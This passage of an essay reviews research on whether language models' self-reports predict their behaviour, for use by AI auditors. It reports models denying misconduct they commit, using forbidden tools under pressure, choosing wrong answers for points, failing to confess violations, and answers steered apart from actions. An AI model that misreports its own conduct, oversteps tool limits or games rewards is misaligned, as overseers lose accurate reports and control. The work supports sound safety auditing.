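| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked directly about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked in which of two situations it is more likely to act | 0.22 |
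| The model, shown the exact test questions and asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Even a correlation of 0.22 is weak. If predictions and rates follow a normal distribution, an auditor using such answers to pick the worse of two situations would be right about 57% of the time. With a correlation of 0.04, the auditor would be right about 51% of the time.

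The answers also weren't specific to the model that gave them. When the models saw the exact test questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did (0.24). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at direct self-report, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

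The best predictor was the measured behaviour of other models, which required no answers from the model under test. But it failed in an evaluation where customers pressed an airline's AI agent to break company policy, and where models differ greatly. Its correlation there was −0.09, and that of direct self-report was 0.01. These figures are rough because each model faced only seven situations in that part of the test. Still, an auditor most needs information about a particular model where models differ, and neither method provided it there.

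Other research leaves open whether models have any special access to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same task, but it doesn't treat this as proof that they can observe their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it studied, a simple statistical model that saw only the input did as well as the language model. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models' improved predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

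### Why indirect questions did better

Across all nine evaluations, the models' direct answers averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The gap was widest on PropensityBench, where an AI agent under growing pressure can finish its task by using a forbidden tool. Every model answered 0% for every situation there, but the measured rate averaged about 42% among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score.

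If a model puts its chance of using a forbidden tool at 0% in every situation, the auditor can't tell which situation is worst. The auditor can instead describe two situations and ask in which one the model is more likely to use the tool. The model then has to rank the two instead of denying both, and ranking may also be easier than estimating a percentage.

Asking about "capable AI agents in general" helps because the model doesn't have to attribute misbehaviour to itself. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, answers about the model itself were 15 points lower than answers about AI agents in general. The indirect questions seem to elicit general knowledge that the direct question suppresses.

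Models denied misconduct more strongly when the question spelled it out. In one evaluation, a model could earn more points by choosing an answer it believed was wrong. When the question included this explanation, a small Gemini model's average prediction of how often it would do this fell from 75% to 0%, and a small DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. This is a problem for auditors, because precise questions usually work better than vague ones when the respondent is a company.

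The models might know their own rates and conceal them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They asked six models only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so that a model could answer without admitting to any particular one. The correlation between the models' answers and their measured behaviour was 0.00. This suggests ignorance more than concealment, although the experiments can't fully separate the two.

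### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires and four behavioural tasks, and found much stronger links between answers and behaviour under favourable conditions. Answers about broad personality traits, such as whether the model was cautious, predicted almost nothing. Other questions concerned an intention or attitude in the task itself, such as whether the model meant to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

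When a model answered the specific questions and then did the task in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 for three of the tasks. That is within the usual range of correlations between people's stated intentions and their later behaviour. The team then moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
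|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence in an answer | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour disappeared for social pressure because the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both settings, but their behaviour with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to their behaviour without it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall. In the last row, the more strongly a model stated that it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were.

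These correlations measure something different from those of Blandfort and Pawar. Kocielnik and colleagues varied each model's settings and instructions and checked whether its words and actions shifted together. A model could score well on this and still greatly understate how often it misbehaves.

An audit can easily ask about specific behaviours, but that is not enough to make a model's self-reports accurate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The models answered very consistently, but the correlation between their self-descriptions and people's ratings of their actual replies averaged only 0.09. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models how they usually handle everyday tasks,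 such as whether they ask the user questions first. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits studied.

Real users' sessions don't begin with the auditor's questionnaire, so an audit doesn't meet the condition that the questionnaire and the behavior share a conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore advise using separate conversations for safety tests. A developer could copy the model's stated values into its standing instructions, but *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that this did not reliably make choices match stated preferences in a set of dilemmas about AI risk.

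A model's self-report from one conversation can also hold in another if the behaviour it describes is stable. But an auditor can find out whether the behaviour is stable only by measuring it, and then has much less need for the self-report.

The best evidence for asking models about themselves comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models state their preferences among 72 entities that might receive donations. In separate conversations, the models' advice on where to donate matched those preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they liked less. Results were mixed on reading-comprehension questions, and the team found no effect of preferences on performance in complex tasks for AI agents. Asking which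 entity a model prefers is very close to asking where the user should donate, so the high correlations are probably weak evidence of how a model acts when carrying out a task.

### Changing the answers without changing the behaviour

Researchers can use activation steering to study what links a model's answers to its actions. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed pattern to them, called a direction, can shift its output. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues applied the same directions to four small open models while they filled in questionnaires and while they played two risk-taking games.

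Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking or personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had only a weak, inconsistent effect on the answers. Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risks affected both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger numbers.

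The team could push a model's answers towards caution and its behaviour towards risk, or the reverse, by combining directions. This worked in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. They call self-report "at best a weak tamper-prone signal of behavior".

This kind of tampering requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same split, and it covered only one trait in models far smaller than those a frontier audit would examine. The paper cites earlier work in which training on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking, so training can connect behaviour and self-description. But a developer that trains a model on descriptions of a cautious character should not assume that the model will behave cautiously just because its answers are cautious.

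### Reducing socially desirable answers

People often choose questionnaire answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how far nine models could do the same. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and filled in the questionnaires twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression.

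When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the second instruction shifted every model's answers towards the desirable end of all five personality traits. The team then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs and asked the models which statement in each pair was more accurate. The statements in a pair were almost equally flattering, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of desirability. The pairing greatly reduced the shift for most models, although some models' answers still became noticeably more flattering.

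The pairs were somewhat less accurate at recovering the invented personalities, perhaps partly because they produced only half as many answers. Okada and colleagues also told the models to flatter themselves and measured no behaviour. Their method can make answers harder to fake, but even unfaked answers can predict behaviour poorly.

An auditor could ask the model whether it would be more likely to "delete a test that keeps failing" or "report a test that it never ran". The two options should sound about equally bad, since otherwise the model could pick the one that sounds better. The auditor can use the answers to rank the behaviors but not to estimate how often they occur, because even a model that would do neither has to choose one.

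Allowing a neutral answer also changes the result. Across 24 models, Mahajan and colleagues found that stated preferences correlated better with forced choices when models could give a neutral answer or abstain in stating their preferences. When the models could also abstain from the choices, the correlation fell to around zero or below. An auditor should therefore decide the form of the questions in advance and publish it with the results.

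### What an auditor can use the answers for

The most defensible use of a model's answers about itself is choosing what to test. Suppose an auditor lists ten situations in which an AI agent might break a rule but can test only four. Picking four at random gives a 40% chance of including the worst one. With predictions as good as the paired comparisons (a correlation of 0.22), the chance rises to about 55%, again assuming normal distributions. With the measured behaviour of other models (0.53), it would be about 75%. The auditor should use measurements of other models where they exist, use the model's own answers where they don't, and keep at least one test for a situation chosen at random.

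A model can also suggest situations that the auditor hasn't thought of, because its training data includes a great deal about how AI systems fail. Any capable model can do this, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the audited model for this.

Asking a model about work it has just finished is more promising than asking what it would do, because the evidence is still in the conversation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report whether its last answer broke any instructions. The training rewarded the report only for honesty and never penalised an admission. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction, so if half of the answers had broken one, the model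 would have failed to report about 9% of the violations.

OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion and calls the method a proof of concept. An auditor could use such reports to decide which transcripts to read first, but it should also read some where the model reported no problem.

A model's admission about its future behaviour deserves less weight than a supplier's. Suppliers rarely admit to weaknesses they don't have, but rewording a question can make a model do so. When Blandfort and Pawar pushed models towards admitting more, the models' predictions of their own behaviour became less accurate. An auditor should test an admission before reporting it as a finding.

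The auditor also has to choose the test's judges carefully. Contreras compared models' self-descriptions with outside ratings on one broad trait, how helpfully and adaptively a model responds. The self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the ratings of people who judged the same kind of replies. With 25 models the difference is only suggestive, but an AI judge could wrongly appear to confirm what another model says about itself. Logs of the audited model's actions, or ratings from people who read its replies, provide a better check.

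A model's answers cannot replace a test of its behaviour, even if it puts its chance of misbehaving at 0%. If a developer's risk report cites the model's statement that it would never disable a monitor, the auditor should mark the claim "not shown" until someone has given the model a chance to disable one and recorded what it did.
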